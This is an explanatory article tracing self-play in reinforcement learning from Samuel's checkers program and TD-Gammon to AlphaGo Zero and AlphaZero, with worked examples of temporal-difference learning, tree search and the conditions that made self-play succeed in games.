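# Self-play from TD-Gammon to AlphaZero, and whether it works outside games

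## What self-play is and what it needs

Self-play trains an AI system on experience it produces itself, either by playing against its current or past versions or by working on tasks those versions set. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. Its best-known successes are in board games, where programs that began with random moves at backgammon, chess and Go ended up at or above the level of the best human players. Researchers have since tried it on language models, which write coding or mathematics problems for themselves and then train on their own attempts to solve them. How well self-play works outside games depends a good deal on how much of the early success came from the method itself and how much came from conditions that board games provide automatically.

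### Learning from the result of a game

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The position is the number of counters left, and an action is removing one or two. A policy is a player's rule for picking an action in each position. In large systems it is usually a neural network, but here a table with four rows would do. The reward is the number the player learns from, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss and is given only when the game ends.

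Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the general aim. An agent (the learner) acts in an environment (here the pile, the rules and the other player) and looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The value function of a policy π gives that sum for any starting position s:

V_π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ], with s₀ = s

Here s_t and a_t are the position and the action at step t, R is the reward, and E is the average over chance events and the policy's actions. In the counter game, every reward before the last is zero, so the value of a position is the probability of winning from it.

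Suppose both players move at random. With one counter left, the player to move always wins, so the value is 1. With two left, that player takes both and wins half the time, and otherwise takes one and loses, so the value is 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/4 for three counters and 5/8 for four. Now suppose a player uses these values to choose a move from four counters. Taking one leaves a position worth 1/4 to the opponent, while taking two leaves one worth 1/2. Taking one is therefore better, and it is also the perfect move, because a player facing three counters always loses to good play. So a player can play this game perfectly by looking one move ahead and using the values from random play.

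A learner has to estimate such values from finished games, which is difficult because the reward comes so late. Suppose the first player takes two counters, the opponent takes one, and the first player takes the last. The opening move was a blunder, since the opponent could have won by taking both remaining counters, but the first player still received a reward of 1. Dividing the credit for a result among the moves that led to it is called the "temporal credit assignment" problem. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described it as one of the main reasons why reinforcement learning had had so few large practical successes. Averaging over many games helps because, under random play, opening with one counter wins three games in four and opening with two wins only half. Temporal-difference learning is usually quicker. It moves the estimate for each position a little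 toward the estimate for the next position, so the result gradually affects the estimates for earlier positions, back to the start of the game.

### Why a system should play itself

The counter game needs a second player, which could be a person, a fixed program or the learner itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as the agent interacting with copies or past versions of itself.

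One attraction of self-play is that nobody has to supply examples of good play. In supervised learning, the usual alternative, a teacher gives the correct answer for every training example, which for a hard game means collecting and encoding experts' judgement. Tesauro, whose program TD-Gammon learned backgammon from random play, thought this judgement was less reliable than it looked. Over the previous twenty years, backgammon and Othello experts had abandoned beliefs that nearly all of them once held, and a program trained to imitate them would have learned their mistakes as well as their skill.

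The other attraction is that the opponent, as a copy of the learner, improves along with it and so is always about the right strength. A player who loses every game to a grandmaster, or wins every game against beginners, learns little about which moves were good.

Self-play is nearly as old as AI research. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program called Alpha that adjusted its scoring formula while playing Beta, a copy whose formula stayed fixed during each game. Whenever Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Donald Michie's MENACE, from the early 1960s, learned tic-tac-toe using a matchbox for each position and coloured beads for the possible moves. Beads were added or removed after each game, depending on the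 result.

In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) count both among the early attempts at learning by self-play. They add that researchers later largely abandoned such systems, which scaled badly and had weak internal representations of the game. Self-taught programs also tended to develop eccentric strategies that looked clever but did poorly against experts.

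### Two forms of self-play

In the symmetric form of self-play, a learner plays a fixed game against itself. A standard example is checkers, which is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. Since the two players are equally strong, each can expect about half of the points.

In the proposer and solver form, one role invents tasks and the other attempts them. A single model often plays both. For example, the proposer might write a programming puzzle and the solver a program to answer it. A checker, which is a program such as a code interpreter, then judges the answer by fixed rules. This form of self-play doesn't depend on any particular game, but it loses the automatic balance in difficulty, because nothing in the set-up keeps the puzzles from being trivial or far too hard for the solver.

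Pollack and Blair modeled this problem as a game between a teacher who asks questions and a student who answers them. If the teacher is rewarded when the student succeeds, it does best by asking easy questions. If it is rewarded when the student fails, it does best by asking questions the student cannot answer at all. Either way, the student learns little. Pollack and Blair preferred to let the student act as its own teacher, though they did not think this was safe. The two roles can settle into an arrangement that suits both but improves neither, which they call a "mediocre stable state". For instance, two copies of a chess player might always play for a draw or take turns losing on purpose. Their everyday example is a student who answers every question correctly and gives the teacher a good evaluation in return for never asking harder ones.

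### Why the tasks should be of middling difficulty

To make the point about difficulty more exact, suppose a solver attempts one task eight times, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Many training methods compare each attempt's reward with the group average. They make attempts that scored above the average more likely in future and those that scored below it less likely, in proportion to the gap.

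| Successes in 8 attempts | Average reward | Gap for each success | Gap for each failure | Mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (no successes) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | (no failures) | 0 |

In the top and bottom rows, every gap is zero because all eight attempts earned the same reward. There is no reason to prefer one attempt to another, so the policy doesn't change. For a solve rate p (the share of attempts that succeed), the mean squared gap is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

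Pollack and Blair saw much the same pattern in an experiment with a backgammon network that learned through small random changes to its weights. The current champion and a slightly altered challenger each played the same fixed opponent with the same dice. The champion's weights moved toward the challenger's only if the champion lost all its games and the challenger won all of its own. Against a weak opponent, learning was fast while the chance of winning was near 50%, then slowed as wins became routine. Against a strong opponent, learning was very slow at first and sped up as the chance of winning rose toward 50%. Using the champion itself as the opponent worked better than using any of the three fixed opponents they tried. The learning curves average only four runs each, and the weights can change only when the two players' results differ, so the experiment illustrates the arithmetic more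 than it independently proves it.

A solve rate of one half does not guarantee learning either. A solver that guesses the flips of a fair coin will be right half the time no matter how long it trains. The gaps in the table are then as large as they can be, but they are entirely due to chance.

### Seven conditions

A game like checkers has advantages for self-play that are easy to overlook because most familiar board games share them. Seven are listed separately here because a task outside games may have some and lack others. They are not ranked by importance.

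1. An exact, fast simulator that can restart at will. A simulator is a program that computes what follows from each action. Samuel picked a game for his research partly because its rules are definite and known, and remarked that many problems of economic importance fail that test. Tesauro made a similar point about leaving games behind: with a simulated board the supply of experience is potentially unlimited, whereas a program that learns to trade may have only a fixed amount of market history to learn from, and one that controls a robot may have to learn how its commands turn into motion.

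2. An exact win signal, meaning the score at the end of a game or task from which the system learns. Samuel's program could not look ahead to the end of most games, so Samuel gave it a stand-in, which was to have more pieces than the opponent. With the sign of that term reversed, he noted, the program would play to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at giving them away.

3. An opponent or task of matching difficulty. The learner's own copy provides this in a symmetric game. In the proposer and solver form the job falls to the proposer's reward, or to a task filter, a rule that decides which of the invented tasks enter training.

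4. Varied experience. A player that always makes its favourite move against itself may go through the same few games over and over, and come out with a terrible strategy that looks sound because nothing in those games exposes it. Tesauro notes that earlier researchers had run into such failures in checkers and Go. Dice reduce the danger by pushing play into positions that neither side would have chosen. In a game without dice, the programmer can vary the starting positions or have the program pick some of its moves by chance.

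5. A result that arrives even under random play. The counter game ends within four moves however badly people play it. In some other games, two untrained players could repeat the same moves for ever unless the rules forbid it, and then no reward comes and learning never starts. A solver that cannot stumble on even one correct answer is stuck in the same way, in the top row of the table.

6. A step that yields better actions than the current policy. Training needs something better than the policy's present behaviour to move toward. In the counter game, looking one move ahead provided it. Samuel used a deeper version of the same trick, now called search: the program tried out possible continuations before choosing a move. Samuel observed that the quality of the scoring formula matters less the further ahead the program looks, so the score from the end of a line of play could serve to correct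 the score of the position at its start. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, self-play guided by search, also depend on a step of this kind. A learner without search has to rely on the win signal to separate its better attempts from its worse ones.

7. A game in which beating oneself means getting better. Zhang and colleagues call a game transitive if, whenever strategy A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Strategies then form a ladder, and a learner that defeats its previous version has gone up a rung. Rock-paper-scissors has no ladder. A learner there can switch from rock to paper, from paper to scissors and from scissors back to rock, beating its last version every time and getting nowhere. This is less hopeless than it sounds, since Pollack and Blair cite a proof that in zero-sum games, of which rock-paper-scissors is one, self-play of a suitable kind converges on optimal play for both sides.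 Much depends on which past versions the learner has to face. If it trains against the whole record of its earlier play, and not just the latest version, its average behaviour drifts toward an even mix of the three moves, which no opponent can exploit.

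## TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon from random play

Researchers had largely given up on self-play when Gerald Tesauro of IBM tried it on backgammon in the early 1990s. His program, TD-Gammon, started from random moves, and within a few years its later versions played almost as well as the best human players. The result also started an argument about how much credit the learning algorithm deserved. Backgammon meets most of the conditions for self-play without any help from the programmer, so the game's features may explain part of the success.

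In backgammon, two players roll two dice to move 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. The first to take all their checkers off the board wins, and the win counts double, as a "gammon", if the loser has not taken any off. A player who lands on a lone opposing checker (a "blot") hits it, sending it back to the start of its route. Two or more checkers on a point stop the opponent from landing there. Once the two sides have passed each other, neither can hit or block the other, and the rest of the game is a race.

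Looking many moves ahead, which made chess programs strong, is impractical in backgammon. There are 21 possible dice rolls, each allowing about 20 legal moves, so every turn has several hundred continuations, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A backgammon program therefore has to judge positions well without much calculation. Tesauro explained in 1995 that programmers had tried to copy that judgement from human experts and had found it extremely hard.

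### How the program chose moves and learned

TD-Gammon used a neural network to estimate the result of a game from the board position. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) describes the board with 198 numbers. Each of the 24 points has four inputs for White and four for Black. The first three register one, two or three checkers, and the fourth counts any beyond three. In the version given in *State encoding TD-Gammon*, a page of university lecture notes, the fourth input is half the number of checkers beyond three, so it equals 1 when a point holds five. The six remaining inputs cover checkers waiting to re-enter after a hit, checkers already off the board, and whose turn it is. None of the inputs measures a strategic feature, such as the strength of a blockade.

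A layer of up to 40 hidden units sits between the inputs and the outputs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. This layer lets the network represent nonlinear judgements, in which the value of a checker on one point depends on where the other checkers are. A network without hidden units can do little more than add up fixed bonuses and penalties. This difference later became central to the argument about why TD-Gammon worked.

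The network's four outputs estimate White's chances of a plain win (p₁) and a gammon (p₂), and Black's chances of the same (p₃ and p₄). White's expected payoff is p₁ + 2p₂ − p₃ − 2p₄. After each roll, the program listed every legal move, ran the network on each resulting position and took the move with the best expected payoff for the side to play. The same network moved for both sides. Its weights started out random, so its first games were random too, and they often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 for competent players.

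The learning rule was TD(λ), a form of temporal-difference learning that Richard Sutton proposed in 1988. After the move at step t, it changes the weights w by

w_{t+1} − w_t = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) Σ_{k=1…t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w Y_k

Here Y_t is the network's estimate at step t, and α is a small number that scales each weight update. The gradient ∇_w Y_k measures how much the estimate for position k would change if each weight changed slightly. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the difference Y_{t+1} − Y_t also corrects the estimates for earlier positions. When the game ends, the actual result z replaces Y_{t+1}.

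Suppose a game has only two positions and White wins it. For simplicity, the evaluator has one weight for each position, and that weight is its estimate of White's chances. The weights start at 0.5 for the first position and 0.6 for the second. Let α be 0.1 and λ be 0.7, the values Tesauro used. When the second position appears, the estimate has risen by 0.1, so the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, to 0.51. Then White wins, so z = 1 and the surprise is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The second weight rises by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, to 0.64. The first weight rises by 0.7 times as much, 0.028, to 0.538.

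With λ = 0, the first weight would have stayed at 0.51, because only the next estimate would have affected it. With λ = 1, it would have reached 0.55, exactly as if the program had compared the first estimate with the final result.

In the real network, each weight affects the estimates for an enormous number of positions. This is essential because backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, and 200,000 games of normal length contain only about ten million. The network has to estimate the value of nearly every position from its resemblance to positions in those games.

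### What it learned without built-in knowledge

Tesauro did not expect much from training one network on whole games. He included the run mainly as a baseline for more sensible approaches, but it worked well. The best network had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation.

Tesauro measured its strength against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program that played at about the level of commercial backgammon software. The table also includes a network that learned by imitating a human expert's choices in more than 15,000 positions, and Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games using hand-made features, extra inputs that describe things experts care about. It won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

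| Player | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|
| Network with random weights | about 1% |
| Human beginner | about 40% |
| Network imitating an expert, raw board only | 59.4% |
| Intermediate human player | about 60% |
| Neurogammon | 65% |
| Self-play network, raw board only | 66.2% |
| Human expert | about 75% |

In direct play over 10,000 games, the network trained only on its own games beat the imitating network by 55% to 45% and tied with Neurogammon, the best program Tesauro had built from expert play. In the tests against Gammontool, Gammontool's algorithm finished the race for both sides, which hid the self-play network's weakness at racing. Boyan (1992) soon confirmed the results independently.

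The two kinds of training also produced different styles of play. The imitating network favoured blocking, as its human teacher did, which often led to complicated positions that it evaluated badly. The self-play network ran and fought more. Tesauro saw a possible advantage of self-play in this, because a learner that copies an expert can end up in positions it cannot handle, whereas a self-taught one practises in the positions its own style produces.

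### Features, search and matches against experts

The version of TD-Gammon that challenged world champions had some human knowledge built in. In *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, Tesauro (1994) rated the network with raw board inputs as a strong intermediate player. TD-Gammon reached master level only after he added Neurogammon's hand-made features.

A shorter conference paper, also titled *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, describes an early network of this kind. It had 80 hidden units and trained for more than 300,000 games, which took more than a month of computer time. It won 73% of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon. In an all-day match with Bill Robertie, a two-time world champion, it won 13 games and lost 18.

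Version 1.0 of TD-Gammon, the first with the features, played 51 games against Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis in late 1991 and lost 13 points, or about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0 had much more training and a two-ply search, which looks slightly further ahead before choosing a move. It lost 7 points in 38 exhibition games against top players in 1992. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session with Robertie by one point, after leading until the last game.

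Forty games are too few to show who is better. If each game were worth one point, luck alone would typically put two equal players about six points apart (the square root of 40), and gammons and doubled stakes make the swings larger. The experts' analysis of individual moves is better evidence. Robertie judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, then one of the top-ranked players in the world, studied dozens of its games and concluded that its positional judgement was far better than his own, though he still had an edge in some technical endings. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) assessed TD-Gammon with a shallow search as better than even the best human players.

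The program also changed how people play. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had answered an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means moving a checker alone to a valuable point and hoping that the opponent doesn't hit it. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out slotting and the alternative, "splitting" the two checkers furthest from home, many times with random dice. Splitting came out ahead. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, and Tesauro reported that by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play with these rolls. The network with raw inputs already preferred splitting, so the preference did not come from the hand-made features.

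### Tesauro's explanations

Existing theory gave little reason to expect any of this. The proofs that temporal-difference learning settles on correct predictions applied only to linear networks, and not to a learner whose own choices change the games it learns from. Tesauro had worried in 1992 that such a learner might get stuck in a self-consistent strategy that was far from the best. In 1995 he offered several reasons why TD-Gammon had not.

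One advantage was the dice, which vary the positions and help bring even random games to an end. The rule that checkers move only forward unless an opponent hits them also helps to end games. Self-play had run into trouble in games without these advantages. Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, list chess, Go and tic-tac-toe among the games where most attempts had met serious difficulties, because the players either kept drawing or repeated a narrow range of games. According to Tesauro, researchers working on Othello and Go had found it important to add random noise to training.

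Dice also make the value function smoother. In chess, the value of a position under perfect play is a win, a loss or a draw, and moving one piece by one square can turn a win into a loss. In backgammon, the value is a probability, and a small change in the position usually changes it only a little. A smoother function is easier to learn for a network that evaluates positions by their similarity to others.

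The program could also choose good moves without accurate estimates. TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, while master-level choices often depend on much smaller differences. But the moves available on one turn lead to similar positions, so the network tends to misjudge them all by about the same amount, and the errors cancel when the moves are compared. Tesauro had illustrated in 1992 that the choice depends on how the estimates rank the moves, using two moves whose true chances of winning were 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates them at 0.719 and 0.621 picks the right move even though both estimates are far too low, while nearly exact estimates of 0.842 and 0.843 would lead it to pick the wrong one.

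During training, too, more accurate predictions did not always lead to better play. When Tesauro trained networks only on the last phase of the game, in which both sides take their checkers off, the networks' predictions kept improving, but their moves usually got better for several tens of thousands of games and then got worse.

Finally, a learner can start backgammon with simple ideas. In its first few thousand games, the network learned to hit the opponent, avoid leaving blots and build protected points. A linear formula can express all three, and it already plays better than a typical human beginner. The network learned subtler judgements later. For example, the 7 point is valuable early in the game for blocking the opponent and landing checkers on the way home, but a liability once all the other checkers are home. Tesauro guessed that chess and Go would not offer such an easy start,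 because the value of a piece in those games depends more on its relation to other pieces.

Applications outside games may lack a full simulator, so Tesauro advised starting with tasks where a program could simulate most or all of the environment. One example was robot path planning in cases where the hard part is choosing the route rather than controlling the motors.

### Pollack and Blair's test

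Most of these explanations concern backgammon more than temporal-difference learning. Pollack and Blair therefore tested how well a much simpler method could learn the same game. Their network had 20 hidden units, 3,980 weights and nearly the same inputs as Tesauro's, and all its weights started at zero. They trained it by hill-climbing, which makes a small random change to the weights and keeps it if it seems to help. The method did not correct value estimates after each move or work out which weights had contributed to a win.

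In each generation, the current champion played a challenger, which was a copy of itself with random noise added to the weights. They played pairs of games with the same dice rolls and the order of play reversed, to reduce the effect of luck. At first the challenger had to win three games out of four. If it did, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way toward the challenger's. Replacing the champion outright would have risked losing it to a weaker player that had won by luck.

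Pollack and Blair measured progress against PUBEVAL, a public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The champion's win rate rose from zero to about 33% by generation 20,000 and then began to slip, because weak challengers were winning by luck. Raising the requirement for challengers to five wins out of six, and later to seven out of eight, brought the rate to 40% by generation 100,000. The best player they produced won about 45% of its games.

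The method was sensitive to its settings. Of ten further runs with the same schedule, only one produced a competitive player. Pollack and Blair then tied each increase in the requirement to how often challengers were winning. All ten new runs produced competitive players, though none was quite as good as the first.

Random changes kept helping even as the champion got stronger, when improvements might be expected to become rarer. Pollack and Blair sampled a thousand slightly altered copies of the champion at each of several distances from it, and found that copies of later champions had a better chance of winning than copies of early ones. Their explanation is that a small change to a good player leaves most of its moves the same, so the challenger only has to do better on a few of them. Self-play also kept the contest even, and the champion itself was a more useful opponent than three fixed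 ones, which were the champions from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the first run.

They also measured how long a game of backgammon stays open. For each move number up to 120, they took positions from 100 games that their final network had played against itself and in which the two sides had not yet passed each other. They then played out each position 200 times with different dice. Until the sides passed each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%. They conjecture that this helps a network learn, because a player who has blundered can usually still win, so later moves still affect the result. They contrast this with Monopoly, which also has dice but where an early lead in property tends to grow. They acknowledge that the range might differ for stronger players.

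### How self-play can settle into collusion

Pollack and Blair call the game between teacher and student the "meta-game of learning". In their backgammon experiment, the challenger is the teacher because it changes the champion, the student, only by exploiting a weakness. The terms describe which weights tend to survive training and don't imply that either network has intentions.

A champion's weights can survive because it plays well, or because its games stay within a narrow range of positions where a challenger rarely gets the chance to exploit a weakness. In a mediocre stable state, the second reason applies, and neither the champion nor the challenger gains by changing on its own.

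Blair and Pollack later described how such a state can form. Suppose an early move leads to positions of type X or type Y. A network that usually goes into X gets most of its practice there and becomes better at X than at Y, so it wins more often by going into X again. Blair and Pollack call learning against a separate opponent that also learns "a two-edged sword". The opponent can break this loop, because it too gets practice at X and removes the advantage. But if both players steer toward X, each one's choice rewards the other for specializing in it, so both keep going there, and their results against each other don't show that they play Y badly.

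Backgammon makes this kind of arrangement hard to maintain. It has no draws, and the dice keep moving play out of any narrow set of positions. Until the final race, nearly any position can eventually follow any other. Taking turns to lose on purpose is also difficult, because a few bad early moves rarely give the opponent an easy win. This plausibly explains why self-play worked in backgammon, but Pollack and Blair did not test it by removing these features from the rules one at a time. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) still treats equilibria in which both sides stop innovating as a key difficulty, and language models that set their own problems can produce degenerate tasks for similar reasons.

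### Tesauro's reply

In an early paper on their experiment, *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair called temporal-difference learning "non-essential" to TD-Gammon's success. In their 1998 article, they conceded that it gave some advantage but still claimed that hill-climbing had reached about the same level of skill as Tesauro's 1992 networks. They had no direct comparison to support this, because they did not have Gammontool or Neurogammon, and Tesauro had never published results against PUBEVAL.

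Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, compared his old networks with Pollack and Blair's hill-climbing networks. Each of his played 10,000 games against PUBEVAL under the same conditions Pollack and Blair had used, including the race, which his networks played badly. The network with 10 hidden units won 50.7%, the one with 20 won 55.7% and the one with 40 won 60.2%. Even the smallest did better than the best network hill-climbing had produced. The fairest comparison is between the two networks with 20 hidden units, and the hill-climbing one had won only 40 to 45%. Tesauro put that gap at roughly 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

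Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only the linear part of the game. PUBEVAL uses two linear formulas, one for the race and one for everything else, so a network that had learned useful nonlinear judgements should be able to beat it. When Tesauro repeated Pollack and Blair's experiment, his best player won 41% of its games against PUBEVAL, and its weights were still very small when it stopped improving. Hidden units with such small weights behave almost linearly, so they add little to the network.

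Later work gives this explanation some support. Çakman (2008), in *Analysing and Exploiting Transitivity to Coevolve Neural Network Backgammon Players*, recounts that Darwen evolved populations of players that beat temporal-difference learning when the networks were linear. But Darwen failed to evolve the nonlinear structure needed for more advanced play. Çakman tried again with a more efficient method and also failed, though limited computing power may have been the reason.

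Çakman also questioned one of Pollack and Blair's supporting ideas, that backgammon contains many cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors and that these help keep a learner from settling on a strategy too early. Çakman found the game to be highly transitive and attributed the apparent cycles to noisy measurements of which player was better.

One explanation for the difference between the methods is how much each learns from a game. Hill-climbing uses a series of games only to decide whether to adjust the champion, while TD(λ) makes a correction after every move. In *Investigating Learning Rates for Evolution and Temporal Difference Learning*, Lucas calculated upper limits on the information available to each kind of method. With common settings for learning Othello, the limit for temporal-difference learning may be hundreds or thousands of times higher. These are limits, not measured rates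 of learning, but they suggest why hill-climbing might stall where TD(λ) keeps improving.

Tesauro was right that the learning algorithm mattered a great deal, and Pollack and Blair were wrong to treat the two results as equal. But their experiment does show, and Tesauro's reply does not dispute, that self-play in backgammon can turn a network whose weights all start at zero into a decent player with hardly any learning algorithm. Much of the early progress therefore seems to come from the game and from having a well-matched opponent, while the learning algorithm accounts for much of the improvement from there to a strong intermediate level. Reaching master level also took hand-made features.

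Results in other games fit this division of credit. Matthews (2006) notes that researchers had applied temporal-difference learning to chess and Go with little success, but found it workable in four games with dice: backgammon, a simplified form of it, pachisi and Parcheesi. Dice may not be the deciding factor, though, because a learner that starts with linear rules also gains less from them in chess and Go. Dice aren't necessary either, since AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero later learned Go and chess from random play, using search to find better moves than the network could choose by itself.

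## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, self-play guided by search

Go has no dice, and Tesauro had guessed that it would not give a learner the easy start that backgammon does. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, nevertheless learned Go from random play and became stronger than any human or earlier program. Like TD-Gammon, it learned by playing itself, but it also ran a long search before every move, and its network learned to imitate what the search found. This made up for some of the help that backgammon gives a learner, though it required much heavier use of the simulator.

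### What AlphaGo Zero left out

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The leading programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. They judged a position by playing it out many times with random moves. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this brought them to amateur level, but progress then stalled short of professional strength.

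AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, used neural networks to guide its search. Zhang and colleagues describe how these networks learned. Two policy networks started by predicting experts' moves. One was fast enough to play out whole games during a search, and the other was slower but more accurate. The accurate one then improved through self-play, and its games provided the training data for a separate value network. The human data consisted of 30 million positions, which came from 100,000 games between top amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine (2017). AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, according to the commentary *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

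AlphaGo used self-play, but only after it had learned to imitate strong players. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) list three other simplifications in *AlphaGo Zero*. The program's only input was the stones on the board, without the hand-made features of earlier versions. It used one network instead of two, and its search relied on that network's estimates instead of random playouts. The remaining system consisted of the rules of Go, the network, the search, and a method for training the network on the search's results.

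### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero repeat the same cycle:

1. The network takes a position s and produces two outputs. One is p, a probability for each legal move. The other, v, estimates the final result for the player to move. In AlphaZero, a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

2. A search starts from the current position. It consists of many simulations, 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero and 800 in AlphaZero's training. Each simulation follows moves through positions the search has already examined until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move along the way. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the rules give the exact score.

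3. The program counts how often the simulations chose each move from the current position. These counts become a new set of move probabilities, π.

4. The program picks a move using π and repeats the search for the other side. This continues until the game ends and the rules determine the result, z.

5. Every position from the game goes into storage with its π and z. The network then trains on a sample of stored positions, and the updated network plays further games.

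The second step depends on a rule for choosing which move to follow. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, give it as the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c_puct · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average result so far of simulations that chose a from s, from the perspective of the player choosing. P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move. N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and N(s, a) is the number of those visits that continued with a. The constant c_puct sets the weight of the second term, a bonus that is large for moves with high P(s, a) and shrinks as a move collects visits. The search therefore gradually relies less on P(s, a) and more on Q(s, a).

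In the fifth step, training reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the network's weights. The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. The third keeps the weights from growing too large, and c sets its strength.

AlphaZero's search requires a simulator that can restart from any position thousands of times. At 800 simulations per move, a game of 100 turns takes 80,000 simulations. TD-Gammon needed the rules of backgammon mainly to list its legal moves and play them, whereas AlphaZero needs the rules of chess to work out what would follow from moves that neither side ever plays. A later program, MuZero, learned a model for this purpose.

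### A search over three moves

Suppose a player has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that the network estimates the player's result at 0.1 for every position the search reaches after A, 0.5 after B and −0.3 after C. In a real search, these estimates would vary between positions. Let c_puct be 1, let an unvisited move have a Q of 0, and let N(s) start at 1, since the search has already visited the current position.

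On the first simulation, the scores are the network's probabilities, so the search follows A. On the second, A still leads, 0.52 to 0.42. By the third, A's bonus has shrunk enough for B to overtake it, 0.52 to 0.45. B's first result, 0.5, then raises its score to 0.80, and the search keeps choosing B until the seventh simulation.

| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
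| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 16 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 40 | 8 | 31 | 1 |

The search first tries C on the 33rd simulation. C's bonus grows slowly while the search visits the others, and by then it has reached 0.57, just enough for C to be selected. The result is poor, and the search doesn't return to C in the remaining seven simulations.

After 40 simulations, A has 20% of the visits, B has 77.5% and C has 2.5%. These shares become the target π for the network, whose probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%. The second term of the loss is about 1.09, and it would fall to 0.61 if the network matched the target. The first term depends on how the game ends. If the network had put the player's expected result at 0.2 and the player goes on to win, that term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the estimate.

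### Why search can train the network that guides it

A network can learn from a search that relies on the same network because the search combines many of the network's predictions. A player who picked moves at random with the original probabilities would expect a result of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.18. With the search's probabilities, the expected result is 0.40. The network rated the positions after B highly when the search reached them, but its initial probabilities for the current position didn't reflect this. Training corrects those probabilities, so the next search from a similar position starts with B as the most probable move and can spend its simulations looking further ahead.

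Samuel's checkers program had also used search, but only to correct its scores for positions. AlphaZero uses search to correct its policy, and trains its value estimate on the final result of the game rather than on the search.

At the start of training, the network's weights are random and its estimates are worthless, so the only reliable information is the score at the end of the game. In positions close to the end, some simulations reach finished games, and even a search with an untrained network can find a winning move. As the network learns to evaluate these late positions, searches from slightly earlier ones become useful too. Accurate evaluations can then spread back toward the opening, much as they do in temporal-difference learning.

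The search also tolerates a fair amount of error in the estimates. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so errors in different directions tend to cancel. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs, assumes best play by both sides, as judged at the furthest positions it examines, so one badly overrated position can determine the choice of move. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) offer this difference as a possible reason why neural networks, which are powerful but sometimes badly wrong, worked better with Monte Carlo tree search.

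Averaging does not correct errors that all point the same way. Suppose the network has swapped the values of A and B, so that A is really worth 0.5 and B only 0.1. The search still shifts most of its visits to B, which lowers the player's true expected result from 0.30 with the network's original probabilities to 0.17 with the search's. According to Trudeau and Bowling, search improves the policy only if the value estimates are accurate enough.

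Self-play can correct this kind of mistake. A program that overrates B will play it often and win less than the network predicted, and training on those results lowers the network's estimates for the positions after B. The correction can be slow because, although each position in a game has its own search result, all of them share one final result, which a blunder fifty moves later may have decided. Trudeau and Bowling give this shortage of independent results as one reason AlphaZero needs so many games.

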